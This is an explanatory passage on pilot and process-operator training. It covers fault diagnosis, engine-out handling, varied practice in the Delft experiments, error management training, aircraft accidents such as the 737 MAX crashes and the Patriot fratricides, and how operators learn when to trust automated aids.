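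Sauer and colleagues thought the two kinds of rule might have conflicted, since one urged reflection and the other action. An instructor could reduce this conflict by teaching trainees to stabilise the system before diagnosing the fault, though the experiment did not test this. Its participants were also beginners who still diagnosed practised faults poorly, so more practice might have removed some of the disadvantage.

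### Knowledge that people can use

Principles failed to help in some of these experiments, but knowing how a device works can help a great deal. In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras describes work with Susan Bovair in which people who understood a simple device learned and inferred how to operate it much more efficiently than people who did not. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1984), Kieras and Bovair traced this advantage to specific knowledge of how the components and controls connect, rather than to general principles or descriptions of the components.

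That result suggests that a training course should include a piece of theory only if it helps the operator choose an action or decide which reading to check next. Operators should learn that nitrogen enters the cabin as a cold liquid, for example, because they can act on that fact when a cooler breaks. They may not need the chemistry of carbon dioxide removal if no control or reading depends on it.

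People may not use even useful theory if they have never applied it under realistic conditions. The crew of flight 447 had studied high-altitude flight, but the BEA doubted that they had absorbed it. Shepherd blames part of this problem on timetables, because companies find it convenient to teach all the theory in one classroom block and put trainees on the simulator later. He argues that people acquire skill by applying knowledge to practical problems, so instructors should teach each piece of theory alongside the practice that uses it.

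Trainees may also build a better mental model of the system by controlling it than by watching it. Rouse and Morris describe an experiment by Kessel and Wickens in which people who had trained by controlling a system manually later monitored it better than people who had trained by monitoring its automatic control. In the spacecraft experiment, the system group knew what their controls did but misjudged how many they could operate at once, so an instructor should make trainees practise handing subsystems back to the automation as well as taking them over.

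### Tracing, predicting and diagnosing

A trainee traces a cause by following its effects through a diagram of the system. In *Training and transfer of a structural fault-finding strategy*, Munley and Patrick (1997) taught this with descriptions and diagrams of five chemical plants. Trainees learned to identify features such as the direction of flow, then work out the pattern of symptoms a given failure would produce.

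Suppose a pump sends liquid through a heater into a tank. If the pump weakens, less liquid passes through the heater and the tank level falls. The heater still supplies the same amount of heat, so the liquid comes out hotter. Once trainees can work this out, the instructor gives them the hot liquid and falling level and asks for the cause. A weak pump would explain both, but so would a blockage at the heater's inlet. Trainees can tell which it is from the pressure between the pump and the heater, which falls if the pump is weak and rises if the inlet is blocked. Working forward first makes sense because people generally find it easier to reason from cause to effect than from effect to cause, as Sauer and colleagues note.

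Before running a fault on the simulator, the instructor asks the trainee to write down what each reading will do and in what order. If the trainee predicted that the temperature would change but only the level falls, the trainee has to explain the difference. Without a written prediction, the trainee can easily watch the same fault and feel they had expected it all along.

Shepherd recommends teaching diagnostic rules one at a time, with problems that need only the rules taught so far. The instructor hides every reading until the trainee asks for it. The requests show whether the trainee is reasoning or only recognising a familiar pattern. Shepherd thinks pattern recognition will not transfer to new faults, but he gives no figures for this. *A Simulator and Training Technique for Diagnosing Plant Failures from Control Panels* (1975), an earlier paper on the same kind of training, points out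 that hiding the readings gives a biased picture of how people solve problems, because they have to report what they look at one item at a time. A real panel shows everything at once. Trainees therefore need to finish on a realistic simulator, as Shepherd also advises.

### One engine out

Engine failure on a twin-engine aircraft shows how one principle can cover several failures. The engines sit on either side of the fuselage, and their turning effects cancel out while both are running. If the left engine fails, the right one keeps pushing its side forward and the nose swings left, towards the dead engine.

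The turning moment from the working engine is its thrust, *T*, multiplied by its distance from the centreline, *d*. The pilot opposes it with the rudder, the movable surface on the tail fin. The force on the rudder comes from moving air and grows with the square of the airspeed, *V*. If *k* stands for everything else that matters, including air density, the size of the tail and its distance from the aircraft's centre of gravity, then:

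- moment from the engine = *T* × *d*
- largest moment from the rudder = *k* × *V*²

Thrust changes fairly little with speed near take-off, but the rudder's force falls quickly as the aircraft slows. At full rudder, the turning moments from the thrust and the rudder balance at a minimum speed of √(*Td*/*k*). Below that speed, even full rudder cannot stop the nose from swinging. The swing also slows the wing on the failed engine's side, so that wing loses lift and the aircraft starts to roll.

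Suppose the minimum speed is 100 knots. At 200 knots, full rudder produces four times the turning moment the pilot needs. At 90 knots, it produces only 81% of what the pilot needs, so the aircraft turns however hard the pilot presses the pedal.

Two remedies follow from the equation. The pilot can reduce thrust on the working engine, and at 90 knots, cutting it to 81% would restore the balance. Or the pilot can lower the nose and regain speed, but this loses height. Banking a few degrees towards the working engine also helps. With the wings level, the sideways force from the rudder makes the aircraft slip towards the dead engine, and the air striking the fin then pushes the nose further in that direction. Banking uses part of the aircraft's weight to stop the slip.

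The principle also explains why it is dangerous to pull up or add power, as a pilot who is losing height may want to do. Pulling up reduces speed and so weakens the rudder, while adding power increases the moment the rudder has to oppose. Close to the ground, the pilot may be too low to gain speed by descending, and can't reduce thrust without losing height. Crews therefore work out their take-off speeds beforehand and stay above the minimum.

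An instructor can now change the failure. Suppose one engine sticks at high thrust and the pilot throttles back the other to land. The aircraft has the same imbalance and need to keep its speed up as it would after an engine failure, but the usual checklist does not fit because no engine has failed. Or suppose damage halves the rudder's effect. The minimum speed rises by a factor of √2, from 100 knots to about 141, and a crew that knows this will plan a faster approach. Trainees should predict these results before they fly them. Landman and colleagues at Delft used asymmetric thrust in their 2018 experiment on unpredictable practice.

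### The function that pilots did not know about

A trainee cannot trace a fault through a component that is missing from the diagram of the system. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). To compensate, it added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. If that sensor wrongly indicated a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again five seconds after the pilot stopped correcting it.

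Pilots did not know that MCAS existed. According to the US House transportation committee's final report (2020), Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave it out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee also documented how strongly Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737.

On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a falsely high reading after take-off from Jakarta. The crew faced a stall warning and conflicting speed and height readings while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the captain had countered these nose-down movements more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered them less. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

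Boeing had assumed that pilots would treat such a failure as a runaway stabiliser and follow the existing procedure, which was to switch off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. But a classic runaway keeps going, whereas MCAS stopped when the pilot corrected it and then started again. On older 737s, pulling back on the control column also interrupted an unwanted nose-down movement. It did not interrupt MCAS, so experienced pilots' mental model, which had been accurate for years, was now wrong. In 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off.

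A crew that knew the older system could still deal with the fault without knowing about MCAS. The night before the accident, other pilots had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They had an extra pilot in the cockpit, switched off the stabiliser motor and reached Jakarta. Their success doesn't justify leaving the new function out of the manual, because the next crew would have had a much better chance of recognising MCAS if they had known what it did.

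Knowing about MCAS was not enough to save Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. After the Lion Air accident, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond, and on 10 March 2019 the Ethiopian crew switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They apparently restored the electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died. The crew had made the problem worse by leaving thrust at its take-off setting, but one bad sensor should never have been able to put them in that position.

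The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once for each high-angle event, and leave the pilot enough control to overcome it. The FAA also required MAX pilots to train in a simulator.

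## Designing practice that is unpredictable and varied

Simulator practice helps on a real flight only if pilots can transfer what they learned to situations that differ from the training. The usual checks reveal little about whether they can, because regulators require standardised scenarios and pilots often know what is coming. Airlines can run practice sessions in the same predictable way.

NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested how much this matters. Their 2013 experiment used a stall, an engine failure on take-off, and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) near the ground. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, they tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly to each emergency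 when it came as it does in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in unfamiliar circumstances.

Geven's explanation was that ordinary drills don't give pilots practice in recognising an emergency, because the pilots already know which one is coming. The copilots of flight 447 had practised for unreliable airspeed in a drill of this kind.

The 747 pilots' skills were clearly narrower than a normal check would have suggested. But the experiment did not compare pilots who had trained in different ways, so it could not show that different practice would have broadened those skills. The unfamiliar versions may also have been harder regardless of training.

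### The same faults, practised two ways

A 2018 experiment at Delft University of Technology that used asymmetric thrust compared two kinds of practice. Twenty airline pilots, with an average of about 17 years in the job, flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Each made 14 practice runs, about half an hour of flying in total. An engine failed during six take-offs and four low passes over the runway, and the rudder failed during four other low passes.

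Ten pilots had predictable practice. They flew all the take-offs, then all the rudder faults, then the remaining engine failures, and most runs exactly repeated the one before. The experimenters told them in advance what would fail and how to respond. Before each take-off, the pilots were also told when the engine would fail and whether to stop or continue.

The other ten practised the same types of fault in alternating pairs of runs. Before each pair, the experimenters told them only that something would go wrong. After the first run, the experimenters explained the fault and the right response, and the pilots then flew a different version. The failures came at different times and in different winds, and engine failures could be on either side. Some of the low passes also had turbulence or poor visibility.

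All 20 pilots then flew the same test from an airport they had not used in practice. During take-off, the right engine's thrust gradually fell to 40%. The left engine briefly faltered too, and the experimenters told the pilots that both engines were unreliable but usable. Later the rudder lost 80% of its effect. The pilots had practised engine and rudder faults separately but never together, and nobody had taught them how to land in that condition. They could land fast or descend steeply with little thrust, and throttling back the better engine also helped.

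| Result in the test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the better engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the final stage flown with helpful differential thrust | 46% | 18% |

At 80 knots, the controls could no longer counter the full thrust of one engine. Three pilots in the predictable group added thrust after losing control of the aircraft's roll, which made the problem worse.

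With only ten pilots in each group, the 70-point difference in successful landings is uncertain. A method devised by the statistician Robert Newcombe gives a 95% interval for it. It starts with a range of plausible true success rates for each group, known as a Wilson interval. Nine successes out of ten give a range of 60% to 98%, and two out of ten give 6% to 51%. The method then combines the distances between the observed rates and the ends of those ranges:

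- lower limit = 70 − √(30.4² + 31.0²) ≈ 27 percentage points
- upper limit = 70 + √(8.2² + 14.3²) ≈ 87 percentage points

Varied practice therefore very probably helped in this test, but the size of the benefit could be anywhere in that range. The varied group found the faults easier to understand, and handled thrust and speed better as they slowed to land. Both groups took a little over 20 seconds on average to name the engine failure, so the benefit did not come from noticing it sooner.

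Before this test, the pilots had faced a surprise unrelated to asymmetric thrust. From lift-off, the displayed speed fell a further knot below the true speed every second. Pilots could discover the fault by comparing the display with the aircraft's nose angle, rate of climb or response to the controls. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify it, and the predictable group took 136. Each group had nine usable times, so the data are consistent with anything from predictable practice being 15 seconds faster to varied practice being 50 seconds faster. The groups also did not differ reliably in how surprised they felt.

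So the experiment gives no good evidence that varied practice improves responses to surprises in general. The benefit appeared in a new situation that depended on the principle the pilots had practised. An airline that varies only the engine failures in its training should not expect that training to make its pilots better at spotting a false speed reading.

The researchers acknowledged that the practice was very short and that they had not trained anyone to proficiency. The test followed soon afterwards, so nobody knows how long the advantage would have lasted. To balance the groups, the researchers moved two instructors and a pilot with more light-aircraft experience into the predictable group, so the assignment was not completely random. If anything, this should have helped the predictable group. A bigger problem for a training planner is that the varied group had changing conditions,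 a mixed order and delayed explanations all at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

### Why practice that goes worse can teach more

Varied practice may help because changing the conditions lets trainees find out which features matter. For example, a pilot who has only practiced with the left engine failed may learn to press the right pedal, while one who has practiced with each engine failed in turn has to learn to press the pedal on the side of the working engine.

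When practice tasks come in mixed order, trainees cannot assume that the last solution will work again, so they have to choose a response each time. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) describes an experiment by Shea and Morgan in which people learned three movement tasks. Those who practised one task at a time did better during training, but those who practised in random order did better on a later task, especially if it was also tested in random order.

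Delaying the explanation makes trainees look for one themselves, as they would have to in a real emergency. In the Delft experiment, the varied group took longer to identify the rudder faults during practice. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of more sensemaking.

An instructor who judges training methods by how smoothly the sessions go may therefore choose the wrong one. Keith reported a similar reversal in her dissertation, *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*. People whose training helped them avoid errors did better during practice, but those who had been free to make errors did better afterwards on new kinds of task.

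### Letting trainees make mistakes

Error management training builds on that result. The trainer gives people basic information and difficult tasks, leaves them to explore, and tells them errors are useful. One standard instruction is "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" The trainer repeats such statements when things go wrong but does not supply the answer.

Keith and Frese combined 24 studies of this method, with 2,183 participants. On average, people trained this way did 0.44 standard deviations better than people trained in other ways, which puts the average trainee ahead of about two-thirds of the comparison group. The advantage was 0.80 standard deviations when the test tasks required a new solution, but only 0.20 when they resembled the training. Studies that measured performance during training found no reliable advantage.

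This fits the Delft result, but it is weak evidence about operators. In 21 of the 24 studies, people were learning software or electronic searching, where mistakes do little harm and the screen often shows their effects at once. The other three used computerised decision-making tasks, which are probably closer to an operator's work. In two of these, error management training did better than its alternatives, by 0.33 and 0.11 standard deviations, and in the third it did clearly worse, by 0.44. None of the 24 studies measured performance on the job.

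The contrast between 0.80 and 0.20 also needs some caution because the two figures come from different studies. The studies with new kinds of task had about 50 participants each, compared with about 127 in the others, and small studies are more likely to produce exaggerated effects.

Two other studies went beyond people learning alone at a computer. In an experiment by Joung and colleagues, described by Keith and Frese, firefighters studied stories based on real incidents. Firefighters whose stories included mistakes by the incident controller later found more problems in new scenarios than those who read only success stories. An airline could use such stories where simulator time is scarce. Gray (2019), in *Team Error Management Training*, trained 97 teams of three and found a positive effect on how efficiently they adapted.

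Permission to make mistakes is probably the most usable part of the method for an airline. The airline needs to keep sessions that allow mistakes separate from the checks pilots must pass to keep flying. Otherwise, few pilots will risk trying something that might not work.

### Flying past the alarm

Instructors also have to decide how trainees should enter an emergency. In some stall training, pilots deliberately fly the aircraft into the stall, past alarms that would normally prompt them to act. Some training experts worry that this could teach pilots to ignore those alarms on real flights.

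Two of the Delft researchers helped to test this in an FAA-funded experiment. Landman, Mol and colleagues (2022), in *Negative transfer of training*, gave 40 airline pilots half an hour of practice at stall recovery. Twenty slowed the aircraft themselves and recovered only when it reached a specified warning or stage of the stall. For the other 20, the simulation started frozen with the aircraft already in trouble. They could study the situation first, but had to respond as soon as the simulation began to move.

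Pilots in both groups improved, losing about 2,840 feet of altitude on average in a stall they expected, compared with 3,230 before the training. In later tests they faced a surprise stall, an unexpected warning that they were about to hit the ground, and a false stall alarm. The groups did not differ reliably in how fast they responded or how well they recovered. Flying past alarms apparently did no serious harm, though with 20 pilots per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

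The two methods may still teach different things. Pilots who had flown into the stalls themselves felt more time pressure during the surprise stall and the ground warning than they had before the training, while the other group did not. Landman and colleagues suggest that the first group had got used to emergencies that developed at their own pace.

However, the group that had flown into the stalls seemed slightly better at telling stalls from other situations. Four pilots from the frozen-start group misjudged the shaking that comes with excessive speed, while none of those who had flown into the stalls did. The pilot flying on flight 447 may have made the opposite mistake. But the overall difference in recognition could have been due to chance, and the researchers compared many measures without correcting for the number of comparisons.

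Landman and colleagues recommend both approaches. Pilots can fly into some stalls themselves to learn the signs. For others, they can close their eyes while the instructor brings the aircraft into a stall, then take over and work out what is happening. The second approach also suits ordinary training simulators, which may not be able to start in the middle of a stall.

### From one principle to many scenarios

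*Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, an FAA-funded review (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), argues that modern aircraft have too many possible states for if-then checklists to cover. Airlines cannot build a training scenario for each state either. If practice transfers mainly to situations that share a principle with the ones practiced, a planner should choose the principle before writing any scenarios.

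NASA's *Training for Emergencies*, notes from a symposium, includes the idea of sorting similar abnormal situations into groups and training with one from each. The Delft result suggests grouping situations by the principle that solves them, even if they appear in different chapters of the manual, and training with several from each group.

To vary practice on the relation between nose angle, thrust and speed, for example, the planner lists the features that can change without affecting it, such as the cause of the fault, the height, the weather, which display is wrong, and what other messages appear. A speed reading can also be wrong in different ways. If all the openings in a Pitot probe are blocked, the displayed speed rises as the aircraft climbs, but if only the front opening is blocked, it drops towards zero. Trainees who have seen only one of these false readings may learn to recognise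 it without learning the relation.

It is hard to surprise pilots with the timing of a fault. The Delft pilots did not know which fault to expect, but they knew one was coming. Instructors can make practice more like ordinary flying by including uneventful runs and by starting faults while the crew is busy with a task such as a radio call or a change of runway. They also need several versions of each scenario, because pilots tell their colleagues what happened in the simulator.

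The planner then mixes in faults that look similar but need a different response. A drop in indicated speed might come from a blocked probe, a weak engine or ice on the wings. If every run in the first hour involves a blocked probe, the crew does not have to diagnose anything.

Finally, the planner reserves at least one scenario for testing and keeps it hidden from trainees. This scenario should use the same principle as the training, in a combination trainees have not seen. The planner can add a test based on an unrelated principle, as the Delft researchers did, to see how far any benefit extends. An airline that wants to know whether the new training works better than the old one also needs a large enough comparison group.

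### A four-hour session

The following timetable applies this procedure to the relation between nose angle, thrust and speed. It is for two qualified airline pilots who take turns flying. No trial has tested this timetable, and an airline would have to adapt it to its aircraft and simulator.

| Minutes | What the pilots do | What the instructor tells them |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | Write down the speed they expect from several combinations of nose angle and thrust | The principle, and that faults may come at any time |
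| 25–50 | Each flies with the speed displays covered, near the ground and at cruising height | Everything, including when the displays will disappear |
| 50–120 | Eight short runs in mixed order: three false speed readings, two weak engines, one real loss of speed and two normal flights | Nothing before a run; the explanation follows it |
| 120–135 | Take a break | Nothing about the next part |
| 135–185 | Two longer flights with ordinary radio calls and route changes; a fault appears late in one of them | Only the route and the weather |
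| 185–215 | A held-out scenario for each pilot, such as a false reading and a weak engine during a descent to an unfamiliar airport | Only the route and the weather |
| 215–240 | Explain what they noticed, expected and did | What actually failed, and when |

Two of the eight short runs can begin with the pilot's eyes closed and the aircraft already slow with its nose high. The announced practice comes early because pilots need to know how readings normally relate before they can recognise one that doesn't fit. During the mixed runs, the instructor lets mistakes develop as long as the pilots can still learn from them, then explains the fault and may repeat it in another form.

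Each pilot needs a different held-out scenario, because both are in the cockpit for each test and the second pilot would know what to expect. A test on the same day as the training shows only what pilots can do while the lesson is fresh, so the airline should keep another scenario for their next visit.

### When variation comes too early

All the pilots in the Delft study could already fly, and most had thousands of hours. Someone who still needs full concentration to hold a heading has little attention left to work out why the aircraft is turning. The researchers did not settle how much variation to use or when to introduce it, and said airlines should consider both carefully before changing their training.

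However, beginners don't always need to wait long. Many participants in the error management studies were new to the software they were learning, and they often benefited from exploring and making errors from the start. But they could usually see what they had done wrong and try again, whereas a beginner who loses control of a simulated aircraft may find out only that it crashed.

A trainee is probably not ready for varied practice until they can carry out the correct response several times in a row when the instructor announces the fault. After that, the instructor might first change which side the fault occurs on, then the weather and timing, and finally mix in other faults.

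If a trainee fails a varied run, the instructor needs to know whether the trainee chose the wrong response or carried out the right one badly. A trainee who chose the wrong response needs more varied examples. One who pressed the correct pedal but let the aircraft swing too far needs more practice with failures that are announced in advance.

### What has to be realistic

The Delft simulator had a cockpit styled after a jet airliner, but it simulated a light propeller plane. The pilots still learned how thrust and speed affect control, though they took the test in the same simulator. A scenario needs to reproduce the features that affect what operators can notice and do. Smoke in the cockpit, for example, affects both.

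On 20 December 2023, a bird went into the left engine of Southwest Airlines flight 554, a Boeing 737-8, shortly after take-off from New Orleans. Smoke filled the cockpit, and within seconds the pilots had trouble seeing their instruments and checklists. They put on oxygen masks, completed the emergency procedures and returned with all 139 people aboard unhurt. The pilots said that the surprise, adrenaline and poor visibility were far more challenging than anything in their training (NTSB, 2026).

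US passenger airlines do not have to simulate smoke realistically in pilot training, and many only discuss it. A discussion can teach pilots which steps to take, but gives them no practice at finding a switch they cannot see or reading a checklist through a mask and smoke. NTSB's *Develop Realistic Scenario-Based Simulated Training for Smoke in the Cockpit Events* asks the FAA and the industry to develop standardised simulations for pilots' initial and recurrent training. The NTSB based this on its investigation of one incident, which the crew handled successfully, and did not test the proposed training. But the case for practising with poor visibility is strong, because the FAA receives reports of smoke emergencies almost daily.

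Changes to the equipment can also help, alongside training. According to an Associated Press (AP) report carried by the US news outlet WTOP, a safety device on the 737 MAX's engines releases oil after a bird strike, which produces a lot of smoke. Air from the left engine flows straight into the cockpit. In May 2026, Boeing and the engine's maker were still developing a software fix. Steve Arroyo, a former United Airlines pilot, told the AP that pilots should practise with smoke at every refresher, about every nine months, to build "muscle memory" for shutting the valve that lets it in.

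Repetition makes sense for that urgent action, but standardising the whole scenario would be a mistake. If every pilot practises with smoke from the same engine just after take-off, they may learn to perform the drill perfectly and still struggle when smoke comes from somewhere else during a night approach. The FAA could specify how thick the smoke should be and which tasks the crew must complete in it, and let instructors vary the source, the timing and the stage of flight.

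## Practising with automation that fails

The pilots at Delft practised with failing engines and rudders. Operators also rely on automation that raises alarms, diagnoses faults and recommends actions. This automation can give bad advice while the rest of the system works, and the operator then has to notice that the advice is wrong and reject it. Good automation is seldom wrong, so operators get little practice at this in ordinary work. Instructors can make the automation fail more often in a simulator, but trainees may then learn to reject good advice too.

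### Relying on an aid too much

*Humans and Automation*, a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, distinguishes misuse of automation (relying on it uncritically) from disuse (neglecting it). False alarms commonly cause disuse. They often arise because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

Research on misuse also describes complacency, which means checking automation less than one should, and automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that the two overlap because attention plays a central part in both. People become complacent when they are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The review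 found that both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and that instructions and training had not reliably prevented automation bias.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. Pilots made better decisions when an automated aid gave them accurate information. When the information was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only indicated where the ice was.

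Training might still reduce a bias that it cannot prevent. Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether experiencing an aid's failures during training helps.

### What one failure teaches

The Berlin group used a version of the spacecraft life-support simulation from the experiments on system knowledge, and added an aid that diagnosed each fault. People could check a diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they had to click on each reading, which then appeared for ten seconds. The clicks showed the researchers how thoroughly each person had checked.

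Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) ran an early experiment of this kind with 24 people. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could fail. The first group later checked the aid more thoroughly. The evidence that they also made fewer errors is weaker. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, 21% of the participants (five people) followed it. If the groups were equal in size, the difference in errors could have been statistically significant only if all five were in the same group.

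*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment with 88 engineering students. All the students first learned to find faults without the aid and passed a test. The researchers then introduced the aid and warned them to always cross-check it. For half the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Every student then received a run of correct diagnoses and, after it, a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final wrong diagnosis.

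| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Had met an earlier wrong diagnosis | Had only been warned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| 20 | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Total | 2 of 44 (5%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |

A single early failure apparently made a large difference. But only eleven people made the error, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty if the early failure had no effect.

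Most of the gap comes from the students who had seen only five correct diagnoses, so the protection may fade as an aid goes on working, but the groups were too small to tell whether it does. In the longer sessions, however, students who had met an early failure checked more throughout, looking at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. The journal article by Manzey and colleagues seems to report the same experiment, so it does not count as a replication.

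Experiencing one kind of failure may not prepare people for another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained two groups of students on ten faults, and warned both that their diagnostic aid might fail. For one group, the aid raised no alarm for two of the faults, and the experimenters told the students which faults they had detected. The other group saw the aid work perfectly.

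In the test, when the aid first failed to raise an alarm, 80% of the warned group missed the fault, compared with 18% of the group that had experienced such failures in training. By the second missing alarm, the groups were nearly equal, at 22% and 18%. The warned group had apparently learned about as much from one failure during the test as the other group had from training. Finally, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, which neither group had experienced before. Of all participants, 74% followed it, and the training made no difference.

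An earlier experiment by the Berlin group found the reverse pattern. People who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not look at the system more often when no alarm was on. A training programme should therefore make each function of an aid fail at least once. Wrong advice deserves particular attention, because Wickens, Clegg and colleagues found in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* that wrong advice harmed accuracy much more than missing advice did when an aid first failed.

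Checking more readings is not always enough to catch a wrong diagnosis. Of the eleven students who followed the final wrong diagnosis in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, five had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. Four of these five seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. An instructor who only counted checks would have passed all five. One possible remedy, which the Berlin experiments did not test, is to ask trainees before they open a reading what value would show that the aid is wrong.

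They also tested engineering students within hours of the failure, so they cannot show whether the lesson would last until an operator's next refresher.

### Three airmen killed by Patriot missiles

The Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system whose computers track and classify aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot's American crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

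Within days, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and hit it, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had also classified as a missile, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss reported in 2004 that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected threats specific to Iraq and how to identify false alarms. The board thought if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

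John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the incidents. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he criticised training that relied on routine drills and left crews trusting the automation too much. Such drills teach people to operate the system quickly, but give them little practice at judging whether its classifications make sense. Hawley argued that supervising automation requires more expertise than the Army had assumed.

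Other causes may have mattered as much. The board found that the system's criteria for this type of missile were too broad. The Tornado had not responded to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had an incomplete picture of the airspace. A US Defense Science Board task force (2005) also blamed poor identification, poor information sharing and an operating approach suited to heavy missile attacks.

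A crew that doubted the classification would therefore have had little to check it against. Waiting was also risky, because the missile, if real, was heading for them. The incidents fit Hawley's account of excessive trust, but they cannot show that a crew with different training would have held its fire.

The task force pointed out how rare real targets were. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that the system mistook an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 5,000. That would produce about eight false missile classifications, nearly as many as the real missiles. Crews needed to know how often the system would be wrong when it indicated a missile. In this example, it would be wrong almost half the time, even though it would classify 99.98% of friendly sorties correctly.

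### How much evidence should it take?

An operator who doubts the automation can err by following wrong advice (a miss) or by rejecting correct advice (a false rejection). Correct decisions carry no penalty in this calculation.

The operator also needs an evidence ratio, which is how likely the observed evidence would be if the automation were wrong, divided by how likely it would be if the automation were right. The operator should reject the advice when:

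evidence ratio > (chance it is right / chance it is wrong) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a miss)

These are the chances before the operator looks at the evidence. The rule comes from comparing average losses. Rejecting the advice is better when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the loss from a miss, exceeds the chance that it is right, multiplied by the loss from a false rejection. The evidence then multiplies the odds that the advice is wrong by the evidence ratio.

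Suppose a miss costs 500 times as much as a false rejection:

- With one failure in 1,000, the threshold is 999 × 1/500, or about 2.
- With one failure in five, as in a dense training session, it is 4 × 1/500, or 0.008.

With a threshold of 2, the operator should reject the advice only if the evidence is at least twice as likely when the automation is wrong as when it is right. With a threshold of 0.008, the operator should reject it even if the evidence is 100 times as likely when the automation is right as when it is wrong.

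To see how this affects decisions, suppose a simple cross-check disagrees with 90% of wrong diagnoses and 10% of correct ones. A disagreement then has an evidence ratio of 9, and an agreement about 0.11. The table gives the total penalty for 1,000 diagnoses, counting a false rejection as 1 and a miss as 500.

| What the operator does | One wrong in 1,000 | One wrong in five |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every diagnosis | 500 | 100,000 |
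| Rejects a diagnosis when the check disagrees | 150 | 10,080 |
| Rejects every diagnosis | 999 | 800 |

In the dense session, rejecting every diagnosis, including those that the check supports, leads to the smallest loss. A trainee who learns to do this is right about the session, but in service the same habit leads to almost seven times as much loss as relying on the check, and about twice as much as following the aid blindly.

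Checking an aid and rejecting its advice are different habits, though. In service, this check reduces the average loss per diagnosis from 0.5 to 0.15, counting a false rejection as 1, so it is worthwhile if making it adds a loss of less than about a third of a false rejection. Frequent simulated failures do no harm if they only teach trainees to make easy checks, but they may also teach them to reject advice that has passed the check.

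The Berlin experiments do not list how often people rejected correct diagnoses among their measures, so they cannot show how common this is. However, their results suggest that distrust can linger. Students who had experienced an early failure gradually regained some trust as the aid worked correctly, but their ratings never reached those of students who had not experienced one.

### Correcting the threshold

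Instructors cannot copy the real failure rate in training. If the automation fails once in 1,000 diagnoses, a trainee working at the pace of the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, with five diagnoses in half an hour, would need 100 hours to see one failure on average. Failures therefore have to be more frequent in training than in real work, and the programme needs to correct for that difference.

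The instructor can begin by telling trainees how often the aid is likely to fail in service and how much more often it will fail in the session. But warnings did little in the Berlin experiments, so trainees should also practise using these rates. After each case, the instructor can ask whether they would reject the advice if the aid failed one time in five, and then if it failed one time in 1,000. Suppose the evidence is equally likely whether or not the aid has failed, so its ratio is 1. With the costs above, trainees should then reject the advice in the session and accept it in service.

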